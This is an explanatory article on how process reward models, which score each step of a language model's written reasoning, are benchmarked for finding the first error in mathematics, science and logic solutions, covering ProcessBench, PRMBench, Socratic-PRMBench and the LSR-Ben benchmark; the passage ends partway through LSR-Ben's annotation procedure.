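# How process reward models are tested for error detection in science and logic

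## What a process reward model does and how its error detection is scored

Large language models solve many problems by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that estimates whether each step of this reasoning is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. Researchers developed the method on mathematics, where final answers are easy to check, and most tests of it still use mathematics. In science and logic, a PRM has to check for somewhat different errors. For example, a step in a chemistry solution can be wrong because of faulty arithmetic or because it states something false about chemistry, in which case the calculations after it may all be correct.

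A step is a segment of a written solution that the scoring model judges as a unit. In the simplest case, each step is a line of text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to start each step on a new line. When solutions come from many models, some models write in fragments and others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had a language model redraw the breaks between steps for their mathematics benchmark, *ProcessBench*, without changing the wording.

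A short problem will serve for illustration. How many grams of oxygen gas does it take to burn 16 g of methane completely? (A mole is a fixed number of molecules, and the molar mass of a substance is the mass of that many.) A correct solution might run:

1. The problem gives 16 g of methane.
2. Methane, CH₄, has a molar mass of 16 g/mol, so this is 1 mole.
3. Methane burns as CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O, so 1 mole of methane needs 2 moles of oxygen gas.
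4. Oxygen gas, O₂, has a molar mass of 32 g/mol.
5. 2 × 32 = 64, so the answer is 64 g.

Now suppose that step 3 calls for 4 moles of oxygen gas and step 4 gives its molar mass as 16 g/mol. Both claims are false, but 4 × 16 is also 64, so anyone who checks only the final answer will accept the solution.

### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier is any model that judges reasoning. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to a whole solution. To train it, developers sample many solutions, mark each one by whether its final answer matches the reference answer, and fit the model to those marks. They would mark the methane solution as correct because its two errors cancel out.

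Developers train a PRM on a label for each step instead. Training minimises the sum over all steps of −[yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], where yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and rᵢ is the model's score for it, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum if the step is correct and about 2.3 if it is wrong, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The third kind, the prompted critic, is a general language model with no special training in finding errors. A researcher gives it the problem and the numbered steps and asks for the number of the first wrong step.

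*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of step-level and answer-level training, using grade-school word problems. People inspected solutions whose final answers were right and found a wrong step in 12.4% of those from the best model trained on final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best model trained with step-level feedback. The estimates are noisy, and the first ranges from 2.1% if both annotators had to see the mistake to 22.8% if only one did. The outcome reward model (ORM) also behaved partly like a process reward model, in that its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

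Verifiers also differ in their output. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, separates scalar rewards, which are single numbers, from critiques in ordinary language. Scalar rewards are easy to use in training algorithms but don't explain the judgment, while critiques are easier to interpret but may need further processing before an algorithm can use them. Some PRMs write critiques too, as prompted critics do. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "discriminative" PRMs, which map a partial solution directly to a score, and "generative" PRMs, which write a critique of the step and then rate it. In many generative PRMs, the rating is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as against "no" at the end of its critique. A discriminative PRM can score every step in a single pass over the solution. Writing a critique takes longer,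 but it lets the model redo a calculation or recall a formula before giving a verdict.

### What the scores are for

The most common use of a PRM is to choose among sampled answers. In Best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. A PRM produces several scores per solution, which must be combined into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the lowest score.

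A PRM can also guide a language model as it writes a solution. In one of the training procedures of Uesato and colleagues, the language model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked one, and the process repeated until an answer appeared or the solution reached 15 steps. When they tried step-by-step selection for answering problems rather than for training, final-answer error rates were 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when they ranked complete solutions.

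Step scores can also act as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. An ORM gives a reward only at the end of a solution, while a PRM gives one after each step. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, separately with each. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the ORM and to 84.1% with the PRM.

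Such gains are indirect evidence of error detection, because a PRM can rank a right answer first without identifying where the rejected solutions went wrong. In the paper introducing ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues add that Best-of-N results depend heavily on the model that wrote the candidates. Researchers are therefore interested in tests that require a PRM to locate the error.

### Where step labels come from

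Training a PRM takes labelled steps, and there are four main ways to get them.

Human annotators are the most direct source of step labels. For PRM800K, the public dataset of Lightman and colleagues, they marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral label means the step is technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

Repeated completion labels steps without annotators, but it requires a known final answer. Wang and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the last step of the partial solution good if at least one attempt reached the right answer.

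Another language model can supply the labels directly. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns question answering with document search, took its step labels from QwQ-32B. In an audit of 50 solutions, human judgments matched these labels 84% of the time.

Formal checking restates steps in a notation that a program can verify. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives the example of FoVer, whose labels come from Z3, an automated solver for logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof assistant.

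A formal tool makes the training labels reliable, but the resulting PRM is still a learned judge that predicts whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes this from a programmatic check, which establishes whether the step is correct.

Repeated completion deserves more suspicion than the other three because it counts a step as correct if a right answer is still reachable from it. Suppose a methane solution gives the molar mass of oxygen gas as 16 g/mol. If one of the eight completions switches to 32 without comment and arrives at 64 g, the false step is labeled correct. A sound step can also be labeled incorrect if the completing model is too weak to finish the problem. Wang and colleagues also define a softer label, the fraction of completions that succeed, which would give the false step one eighth instead of one. But this label still measures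 how likely the model is to reach a right answer from the step, rather than whether the step is true. The main criticism in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is that a score that depends on what comes later is a poor guide to where the error is.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since every step needs its own batch of completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search. The method first samples completions from the middle of a failed solution. If any completion succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. It keeps halving the section this way until only the suspect step remains.

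### The first-error task

In the standard test, called the first-error task, the verifier receives a problem and a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ. It must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A prompted critic can state this number directly, while for a PRM, researchers derive it from the step scores.

The verifier is not graded on steps after the first error, because it is unclear whether those steps count as correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 when the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still depend on a wrong number. In the methane problem, once step 4 has put the molar mass at 16 g/mol, the step "2 × 16 = 32, so the answer is 32 g" has correct arithmetic but gives a wrong answer, so two careful annotators could label it differently.

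Jia and colleagues avoid the difficulty by judging whether the solution so far is correct, instead of judging each step separately. A partial solution is correct if it contains no error, so every version that includes the first error is incorrect. Annotators do much the same in practice. Uesato and colleagues asked them for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that has to be undone before the right solution can be reached, and counted everything after it as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first wrong step. They also did this to limit the annotators' work and to make the comparison with outcome labels fairer, since for a flawed solution the PRM's training labels then added only the location of the first error.

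Because the task scores only the first error in a solution, it doesn't test whether the verifier can detect a second, independent mistake. A breakdown of results by error type also counts only the type of that first error.

### F1: one number from two accuracies

Benchmarks in this field usually report a score called F1. Let a be the accuracy on flawed solutions, where a verdict counts only if it names the exact step. Let b be the accuracy on correct solutions, where the verifier must raise no alarm at all. Then

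F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall. The formula is the same, but the ingredients are different.)

If a verifier identifies the exact first wrong step in 40 of 100 flawed solutions and accepts 80 of 100 correct ones, then a = 0.40 and b = 0.80. F1 is 0.64 / 1.20, or about 0.53, which papers usually print as 53. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.60 because F1 is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller value. A verifier that labels every solution correct has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0 even though it is right about 100 of the 200 solutions. A verifier that flags the first step of every solution also has an F1 of 0, because it accepts no correct solutions.

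One PRM came close to the first extreme when Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on LSR-Ben, a benchmark of annotated solutions in science and logic. On a set of mixed logic problems, it accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions and located the error in 1.0% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 2.0.

F1 alone doesn't show which way a verifier errs, because swapping a and b leaves it unchanged. Two further rates describe the verifier's mistakes on flawed solutions. The miss rate is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier passes every step up to and including the first wrong one. The early-alarm rate is the share in which it flags a step before the first wrong one. On flawed solutions, a, the miss rate and the early-alarm rate always add up to 1. If the verifier in the example missed 45 errors and raised 15 early alarms, the remaining 40 solutions would be its exact hits.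 If the first error is in step 4 and the verifier first flags step 5, that counts as a miss, even though the verifier detected a problem.

Sun and colleagues call these two rates "FN" (false negative) and "FP" (false positive). The labels are easy to misread because both rates are fractions of the flawed solutions only. If the model flags an error in a fully correct solution, that lowers b but affects neither rate.

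Solution length also affects the score. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, would clear about 77% of correct solutions with five steps, but only 49% of those with fourteen, roughly the average length in LSR-Ben. It judges individual steps equally well in both cases. A lower F1 on a benchmark with longer solutions therefore does not by itself prove that the subject is harder.

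### From a score to a verdict

Some PRMs label each step correct or incorrect. Others give each step a score, and someone has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The first step that scores below the threshold is then the predicted first error.

The choice of threshold can change which step is flagged, even when the PRM's scores stay the same. In the earlier methane solution, the only false premise is the molar mass of 16 g/mol in step 4. Suppose a PRM gives the five steps scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier flags no step and misses the error. At 0.6 it correctly flags step 4, and at 0.92 it flags step 3, which is too early.

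Raising the threshold can only add flagged steps, so the first flag moves earlier or stays where it is. Misses and b therefore fall or stay the same, while early alarms rise or stay the same. Exact hits can rise or fall, since a higher threshold turns some misses into hits and some hits into early alarms. A sensible threshold lies between the extremes, and finding it requires labelled examples.

Studies differ in which examples they use to set the threshold. For the PRMs in ProcessBench that produced such scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the grade-school problems and used it for the competition problems too. Sun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject, using 20 correct and 20 flawed solutions that they then left out of the test. The second method avoids judging a PRM by a threshold that suits another subject, but it gives the PRM the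 benefit of a few labelled examples in every subject. The chosen threshold also depends partly on luck, because with only 20 solutions in each group, a single solution changes that group's accuracy by 5 percentage points. A prompted critic that returns only a step number has no threshold to adjust, so its balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

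### Types of error

Overall scores don't show which kinds of mistakes a verifier misses. Sun and colleagues had annotators record the type of each first error, and their four main types could all occur in the methane problem.

A computational error is a miscalculation, such as writing "2 × 32 = 62, so the answer is 62 g" in step 5 of a solution that is correct through step 4.

A knowledge-based error brings in a false belief from outside the problem, about the subject, common sense or the world. For example, step 4 reads "oxygen gas has a molar mass of 16 g/mol", and the arithmetic in step 5, 2 × 16 = 32 g, is correct. The mistake in step 4 is easy to make because 16 is the right figure for single oxygen atoms.

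A factual error, in this terminology, contradicts what the problem states. For example, step 1 wrongly reads "the problem gives 32 g of methane", and consistent reasoning from there leads to 128 g. The name is unfortunate, since most readers would also call the claim about molar mass a factual error, but checking that claim requires information from outside the problem.

A logical error draws a conclusion that does not follow from the information available. For example, steps 1 to 4 of a solution may all be true, while step 5 reads "methane needs twice as many moles of oxygen, so the oxygen weighs twice as much as the methane: 32 g". The conclusion does not follow because oxygen and methane molecules have different masses.

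The knowledge-based and logical versions end in the same wrong answer, so checking the final answer could not distinguish them. The categories are also sometimes hard to separate. If step 3 had called for only 1 mole of oxygen gas, the cause might be a misremembered reaction or miscounted atoms on each side, and the annotator would have to guess. Sun and colleagues keep a fifth category, "others", for errors that fit none of the other four.

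Knowledge-based errors seem likely to be harder to catch than other errors. A verifier can catch "2 × 32 = 62" by redoing the multiplication, and the 32 g of methane by rereading the question. But the rest of the solution is consistent with the false molar mass, so to catch that error the verifier must have learned the right value in training or look it up. Knowledge-based errors could still turn out to be no harder to catch, because the molar mass of oxygen is in chemistry textbooks, and a PRM that scores a solution in a single pass can't work through a long calculation.

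## What mathematics benchmarks test and what they leave out

Designers of mathematics benchmarks get flawed solutions in one of two ways. Some collect mistakes that language models made without being asked to and have experts locate them, so the mix of errors depends on what the models happened to get wrong. Others insert mistakes into correct solutions, which lets them choose the mix.

### ProcessBench: errors that models made unprompted

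ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets. It has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to competition or olympiad problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues sampled these solutions so that half of those in each set reach the correct final answer.

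The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. Solutions on which no three agreed were discarded, which removed about 30% of the total. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7% of the grade-school ones but only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. Even in mathematics, experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Removing the disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also leaves out ambiguous solutions that a verifier would meet in use.

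The annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had a right final answer. The figure was 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Skywork-PRM-7B did best among the PRMs released by other developers, with an average F1 of 42.1 over the four sets. Its F1 was 70.8 on the grade-school problems and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues also trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K. Its F1 fell less, from 68.2 on the grade-school problems to 44.3 on Omni-MATH, and averaged 56.5 over the four sets. The best prompted critics scored higher than any PRM, with averages of 61.9 for GPT-4o, 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 87.9 for o1-mini.

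Longer solutions explain only a small part of Skywork-PRM-7B's decline. It accepted 82.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 41.9% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4. If it had wrongly flagged steps at the same rate in both sets, the extra length would have lowered acceptance only to about 76%. The threshold also explains little, since the best one for Omni-MATH raised F1 only from 21.0 to 23.1. The PRM seems to have been worse at judging steps in harder problems.

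Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training labels are at fault. For many PRMs, these labels come from repeated completion, so they depend on which model writes the completions and may not suit steps that another model wrote. They are also less reliable on hard problems, where a right answer often follows a wrong step.

These scores are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, o1-mini scored 87.9, which left little room for the benchmark to distinguish between stronger critics.

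### PRMBench: errors written to order

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the second design. The researchers took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a specified kind of fault, sometimes changing the question as well. GPT-4o also recorded which steps were now wrong. The resulting set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, with an average of 13.4 steps per solution.

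The benchmark has three categories. Simplicity concerns unnecessary steps, soundness concerns false or contradictory statements, and sensitivity concerns details such as a missing condition. These divide into nine subcategories, eight of which have between 750 and 758 problems each. The ninth, multi-solution consistency, has 165 problems and no errors. It tests whether the verifier accepts every step of several correct solutions to the same problem.

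Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, the main measure, PRMScore, covers every step of a solution, not only the first error, and uses the standard F1 from machine learning. For wrong steps, this is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags). PRMScore is the average of this F1 and the F1 for correct steps. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had an F1 of 91.4 on correct steps and 45.1 on wrong ones, which gives a PRMScore of 68.2.

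| Subcategory | The fault in the solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simplicity* | | | | |
| Non-redundancy | unnecessary steps | 50.4 | 57.0 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 58.8 | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| *Soundness* | | | | |
| Empirical soundness | a statement that contradicts established truth | 73.7 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
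| Step consistency | a step that contradicts another step | 71.1 | 69.7 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | a rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 72.2 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | a false statement made with great confidence | 78.6 | 71.1 | 86.1 |
| *Sensitivity* | | | | |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition | 60.3 | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | a subtly altered statement that still looks right | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
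| Multi-solution consistency | none | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

Gemini-2.0-thinking-exp and o1-mini had the highest overall score, 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the problems. Humans scored 83.8. Because about 16% of the steps are wrong, a verifier that approved every step would score about 46 (an F1 of about 92 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones). Many PRMs scored only a little higher, and the average for all 14 was 57.7. The PRMs mostly erred by approving wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 93.8% of correct steps but flagged only 38.7% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and flagged 58.2%.

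The human scores in the table come from a small sample. Three volunteers, each with at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent qualification, handled three subcategories each, so every score is one person's result on 50 problems.

Five other volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark. They judged over 92% of the rewritten solutions to be plausible, wrong, and wrong in the intended way. If that sample is typical, nearly 500 problems in the whole set could be faulty, which would limit the score even a perfect verifier could reach.

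Part of the weakness in simplicity comes from a difference over what counts as an error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged just 5.4% of redundant steps, but a redundant step can be true. The "neutral" label in PRM800K often covers such steps, and Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they trained their own PRM. A PRM trained this way should accept a redundant step. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, had the best result of any PRM in the redundancy subcategory, 61.0.

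### Socratic-PRMBench: errors sorted by the kind of reasoning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, also inserted errors, but they sorted them by what the step does in the solution. They distinguish six patterns of reasoning:

- Transformation restates the problem.
- Decomposition splits it into parts or makes a plan.
- Regather collects the facts, definitions and principles that the solution needs.
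- Deduction draws a conclusion from a premise.
- Verification checks earlier work.
- Integration combines earlier conclusions into a new one.

In the methane problem, the step that gives the molar mass of oxygen gas would probably count as regather, and the final step as integration. Each pattern has two to six error types, for a total of 20.

Li and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions with a pattern for every step. They kept solutions only if the final answer was right and GPT-4o approved each step, and then had GPT-4o insert the errors. Gemini-2.5-Pro checked whether each altered solution looked plausible and contained the intended error. It passed 92.7% of them, which left 2,995 flawed solutions. On a 10% sample, its verdicts agreed with those of three human annotators 93.3% of the time.

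The highest PRMScore was o3-mini's 75.7, and the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0. Almost all the verifiers did worse on transformation, decomposition and regather than on the other three patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored close to 80 on integration but below 60 on decomposition. Li and colleagues suspect that PRM training sets contain many deduction steps and few of the rarer kinds.

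Another possible explanation is the position of the errors. The three weakest patterns have the earliest errors. On average, the first wrong step comes at step 1.5 for transformation, 3.0 for decomposition and 3.1 for regather, compared with 5.4 for deduction, 6.9 for verification and 7.2 for integration. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also tended to flag steps that came after the real errors, and Song and colleagues found that several PRMs detect errors better the later they occur. The benchmark can't easily separate the two explanations, because a solution naturally restates the problem at the start and combines its results at the end.

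Thresholds complicate comparisons between these benchmarks. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 43.6 on Socratic-PRMBench, where it flagged 93.0% of wrong steps but accepted only 22.7% of correct ones. On PRMBench, Song and colleagues scored it 65.1 overall in their main results and 36.2 overall in a separate analysis of bias. Differences this large for one model suggest a change in threshold more than a change in its ability to detect errors.

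### Natural and inserted errors compared

Inserting errors lets researchers directly compare how well a model detects each type. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 64.1% of the wrong steps in the confidence subcategory and 24.1% of those with a missing condition. ProcessBench can't support such a comparison because Zheng and colleagues considered classifying the errors intractable and did not ask their experts to record error types. Even with type labels, natural errors would be spread unevenly, and a rare type might have too few cases for a reliable score.

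Inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make when solving problems. One PRMBench problem asks how many dollars 1,000,000 lire would buy at a given exchange rate. The original solution correctly reaches $1,250. To insert a confidently stated error, GPT-4o added a step after the final answer, beginning "Actually, after a closer look", which changes the result to $12,500. A verifier could flag this step for its sudden reversal without doing the multiplication.

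ProcessBench, by contrast, includes a natural error on a problem that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The false rule appears in the middle of an orderly argument, and nothing in the surrounding wording suggests a mistake.

The two designs can also rank the same verifiers differently. QwQ-32B-Preview beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench by 71.5 to 61.9, but lost to it on PRMBench by 63.6 to 66.8. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 26 points on ProcessBench to 2 on PRMBench, although its PRMBench score comes from the smaller sample. The different measures and the inclusion of redundancy may explain some of these changes. GPT-4o also wrote the PRMBench errors, which could make them easier or harder for it to spot. Whatever the cause, a verifier's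 score on inserted errors may not reliably predict how well it detects natural ones.

Benchmarks built from natural errors become outdated. ProcessBench contains mistakes made by open models from 2024. Later models may make a different mix of errors, and a verifier that catches the old ones may miss the new ones.

### How many of the errors need outside knowledge?

The argument for testing verifiers in subjects other than mathematics is that mathematics benchmarks leave out some kinds of failure, especially false beliefs about the world. If this is right, few of the errors in mathematics benchmarks should require outside knowledge to detect.

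Counting how many errors in ProcessBench are incorrect calculations and how many are incorrect uses of formulas would require annotating the set again. The instructions to its expert annotators list typical errors but put these two kinds under one heading. A verifier can catch an incorrect calculation by recalculating, but it may need to know a formula to catch its incorrect use.

As a rough upper estimate, 37% of PRMBench (2,271 problems) tests for knowledge-based errors. These problems come from the three subcategories closest to such errors: empirical soundness, domain consistency and confidence invariance. Song and colleagues define all three as statements that contradict established truth. The designers chose to make the subcategories equal in size, so the 37% share doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice.

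The published examples suggest that fewer errors require outside knowledge. In the example for empirical soundness, which uses the lire problem again, GPT-4o added a 10% transaction fee. A verifier can catch that by rereading the question, which mentions no fee. The confident claim that the answer is $12,500 is a miscalculation that a verifier can catch by repeating the multiplication. In the example for domain consistency, the solution equates x³ with the cube root of x. This is a false belief about mathematics, but a verifier can disprove it by trying x = 8, since 8³ is 512 and the cube root of 8 is 2.

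The example that most resembles a knowledge-based error is in a fourth subcategory, deception resistance. It misuses the mean value theorem, by which the average rate of change of a smooth real-valued function over an interval equals its rate of change at some point inside the interval. The altered solution applies the theorem to a function with three components. Each component has such a point, but the three points generally differ, so the conclusion fails. A verifier that has learned the theorem's limits can reject the step immediately, though one that hasn't could still refute it with a counterexample, such as the function (sin r, cos r, r) used in the original solution. These few examples can't establish how common each kind of error is, but they show that the subcategory names are a poor guide to the knowledge a verifier needs.

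They also point to a difference between mathematics and science. In mathematics, a verifier can often test a false rule by calculation. QwQ-32B-Preview tested the cosine error with θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is negative while cos 30° is positive, and correctly identified the wrong step. A verifier can't test the false molar mass in the methane problem this way. Mathematics benchmarks therefore contain false beliefs, but a verifier that calculates well can catch many of them without already knowing the truth. This seems to be the strongest version of the claim that these benchmarks leave something out.

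The scores on the three subcategories closest to knowledge-based errors give no sign that verifiers find them especially hard. The 14 PRMs averaged 61.5 on empirical soundness, 56.3 on domain consistency and 64.2 on confidence invariance. They averaged 58.1 on contradictions between steps and 54.4 on missing conditions. The best PRM had the same broad pattern:

| Subcategory | Wrong steps flagged by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Wrong steps flagged by GPT-4o |
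|---|---|---|
| Empirical soundness | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Domain consistency | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Confidence invariance | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Step consistency | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Deception resistance | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 24.1% | 34.7% |

The high figure for confidence invariance may again be partly due to position, because the first error in that subcategory comes at step 11.4 on average, compared with 7.8 across the whole benchmark. Both models do worse on deception resistance, which contains the mean value theorem example, but their low scores may be due to GPT-4o being instructed to make those errors subtle.

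Socratic-PRMBench provides slight evidence in the other direction. Its "regather imprecision" errors introduce misinformation or misuse a definition, much as knowledge-based errors do. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 57.5 on these and 74.7 on deductions whose conclusion contradicts established truth. o3-mini's scores were closer, at 77.3 and 83.3. The PRM may therefore struggle with false background information in particular. But regather errors also come early in a solution, where this PRM is slow to flag any error, and that may explain its lower score.

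### How close the training data are to the test problems

PRM800K uses problems from MATH, which is also one of the four sources of ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own PRM. PRMBench overlaps more closely with PRM800K, because Song and colleagues took its original solutions from both the training and test portions of that dataset. Training on PRM800K may therefore expose a PRM to the correct version of a solution in PRMBench.

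PRMs did not always score well on familiar problems, however. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, named after the PRM800K dataset, scored only 52.0 on PRMBench. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K had a higher F1 on GSM8K (68.2) than on MATH (62.6), the source of its training problems. Its F1 fell to 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. These scores track the difficulty of the problems more closely than their resemblance to the training data. A low score in another subject could likewise be due to harder problems, so it would not prove by itself that a PRM lacks knowledge of the subject.

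### Mathematics as a stand-in for other subjects

One defense of mathematics benchmarks is that many errors are common to all subjects. If step 8 of a solution contradicts step 5, a verifier can notice the conflict whether the steps concern polynomials or enzymes. Circular arguments also have the same form in every subject. If so, a mathematics benchmark could be a fair proxy for detecting these errors elsewhere, even if it tests little knowledge of chemical facts.

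Song and colleagues partly tested this in an extension called PRMBench-STEM. They used a similar procedure to build 1,619 physics, 1,543 chemistry and 2,342 biology problems, with the same subcategories except multi-solution consistency. They conclude that PRMs do worse on these problems than on mathematics. The average score falls from 57.7 in mathematics to between 55.2 and 55.6 in the three sciences.

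Part of that drop may come from the measure. In the science sets, 36% to 37% of the steps are wrong, compared with 16% in mathematics. A verifier that approves everything would therefore score about 46 in mathematics but only 39 on the science sets, even though it judges steps no worse. This could help explain why RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, which accepts about 90% of correct mathematics steps and flags only 18% of wrong ones, fell from 54.4 in mathematics to about 46 in all three sciences.

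The strongest PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2 in mathematics and higher in physics (71.1), chemistry (71.4) and biology (73.7). If its accuracy on correct and wrong steps had been the same as in mathematics, the larger share of wrong steps in the science subjects would have lowered its score to about 67. A PRM built for mathematics therefore judged inserted science errors at least as well as inserted mathematics errors.

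Its step consistency scores are about as high in the sciences as in mathematics, as defenders of mathematics benchmarks would expect: 71.1 in mathematics, 71.1 in physics, 71.6 in chemistry and 79.6 in biology. ReasonEval-7B shows a similar pattern, with 65.9, 66.9, 66.3 and 74.5 in the same order. Small gaps mean little here because the share of wrong steps differs between subjects, but neither PRM lost its ability to detect contradictions when the subject changed.

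More surprisingly, the same holds for false statements. On empirical soundness, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 in mathematics, 78.9 in physics, 77.3 in chemistry and 82.3 in biology. The PRM may have retained enough science from the general language model it was built on to detect the falsehoods. Or GPT-4o's falsehoods may be blunt, or contradict the surrounding steps, so that a verifier can catch them with little knowledge of the subject. When a language model makes a natural error, it usually builds the rest of its solution on that error, so the later steps don't contradict it.

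The argument from shared logic is also limited, because a contradiction between two steps is visible on the page but a missing condition often isn't. For example, detecting that a solution applies the ideal gas law at a pressure where it no longer holds requires knowledge of where the law holds. Many logical errors in science involve both logic and scientific knowledge in this way, and a mathematics benchmark is a weaker proxy for them than for plain contradictions. Testing for them properly requires natural errors from science, which LSR-Ben uses.

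## Expert-annotated solutions in science and logic: the LSR-Ben benchmark

Like ProcessBench, LSR-Ben uses natural errors and human labels, but it covers science and logic. Sun and colleagues, who called the benchmark GR-Ben in its first two versions, collected 3,595 solutions, 1,763 of them flawed, in nine subdomains of roughly 400 each. The PRMs that do best in mathematics score less than half as high on LSR-Ben as on ProcessBench, while the best prompted critics keep more than two thirds of their ProcessBench score. The PRMs may do worse because they were trained on mathematics and can't judge other subjects, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways that could lower the scores.

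### The problems

The science problems cover physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. One computer science question asks which of ten numbers a short Python expression returns when x is 8.

For logic, Sun and colleagues took one dataset for each of five types of reasoning:

- FOLIO tests deduction. Each problem asks what follows from a set of premises, and its designers made sure that formal logic is enough to solve it, without outside knowledge.
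- MIRAGE tests induction. A program applies a rule to lists of numbers, and the solver has to work out the rule from examples.
- CauseLogics tests abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its cause. It gives premises, rules, an observation and several possible causes, and asks for the deepest cause.
- AnaloBench tests analogy. It asks which of four short stories most resembles a given one.
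- LogiQA 2.0 mixes types of reasoning, sometimes within one question.

Sun and colleagues used only the single-sentence stories from AnaloBench because a language model wrote the paragraph-length ones by expanding the short ones, and nobody checked the results. MIRAGE and CauseLogics are entirely synthetic, so a verifier's score on them may poorly predict how well it would judge an ordinary written argument.

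### From problems to labelled solutions

Fifteen models from eight families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude, Kimi and GLM) wrote the solutions. They range from Llama-3.2-3B, which can run on a laptop, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Qwen3-32B then redrew the breaks between steps, as another Qwen model had done for ProcessBench. It changed the wording of fewer than 1% of the solutions, and Sun and colleagues dropped any whose final answer had changed. They also checked 360 solutions by hand and found that the new steps were more even in size and less often incomplete.

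All the annotators had bachelor's degrees, and those for the science subjects had degrees in the subject they judged. A professional annotation company recruited the logic annotators. Everyone had to pass a test before annotating, and they could skip a solution if they thought they knew too little to judge it.

Three annotators read each solution and recorded the first wrong step, the type of error and why the step was wrong. If they disagreed, they went through up to two rounds of cross-checking. In the first, each annotator saw the others' labels and reasons, and either accepted one of them or wrote a rebuttal. In the second, they read the rebuttals and could change their minds again.

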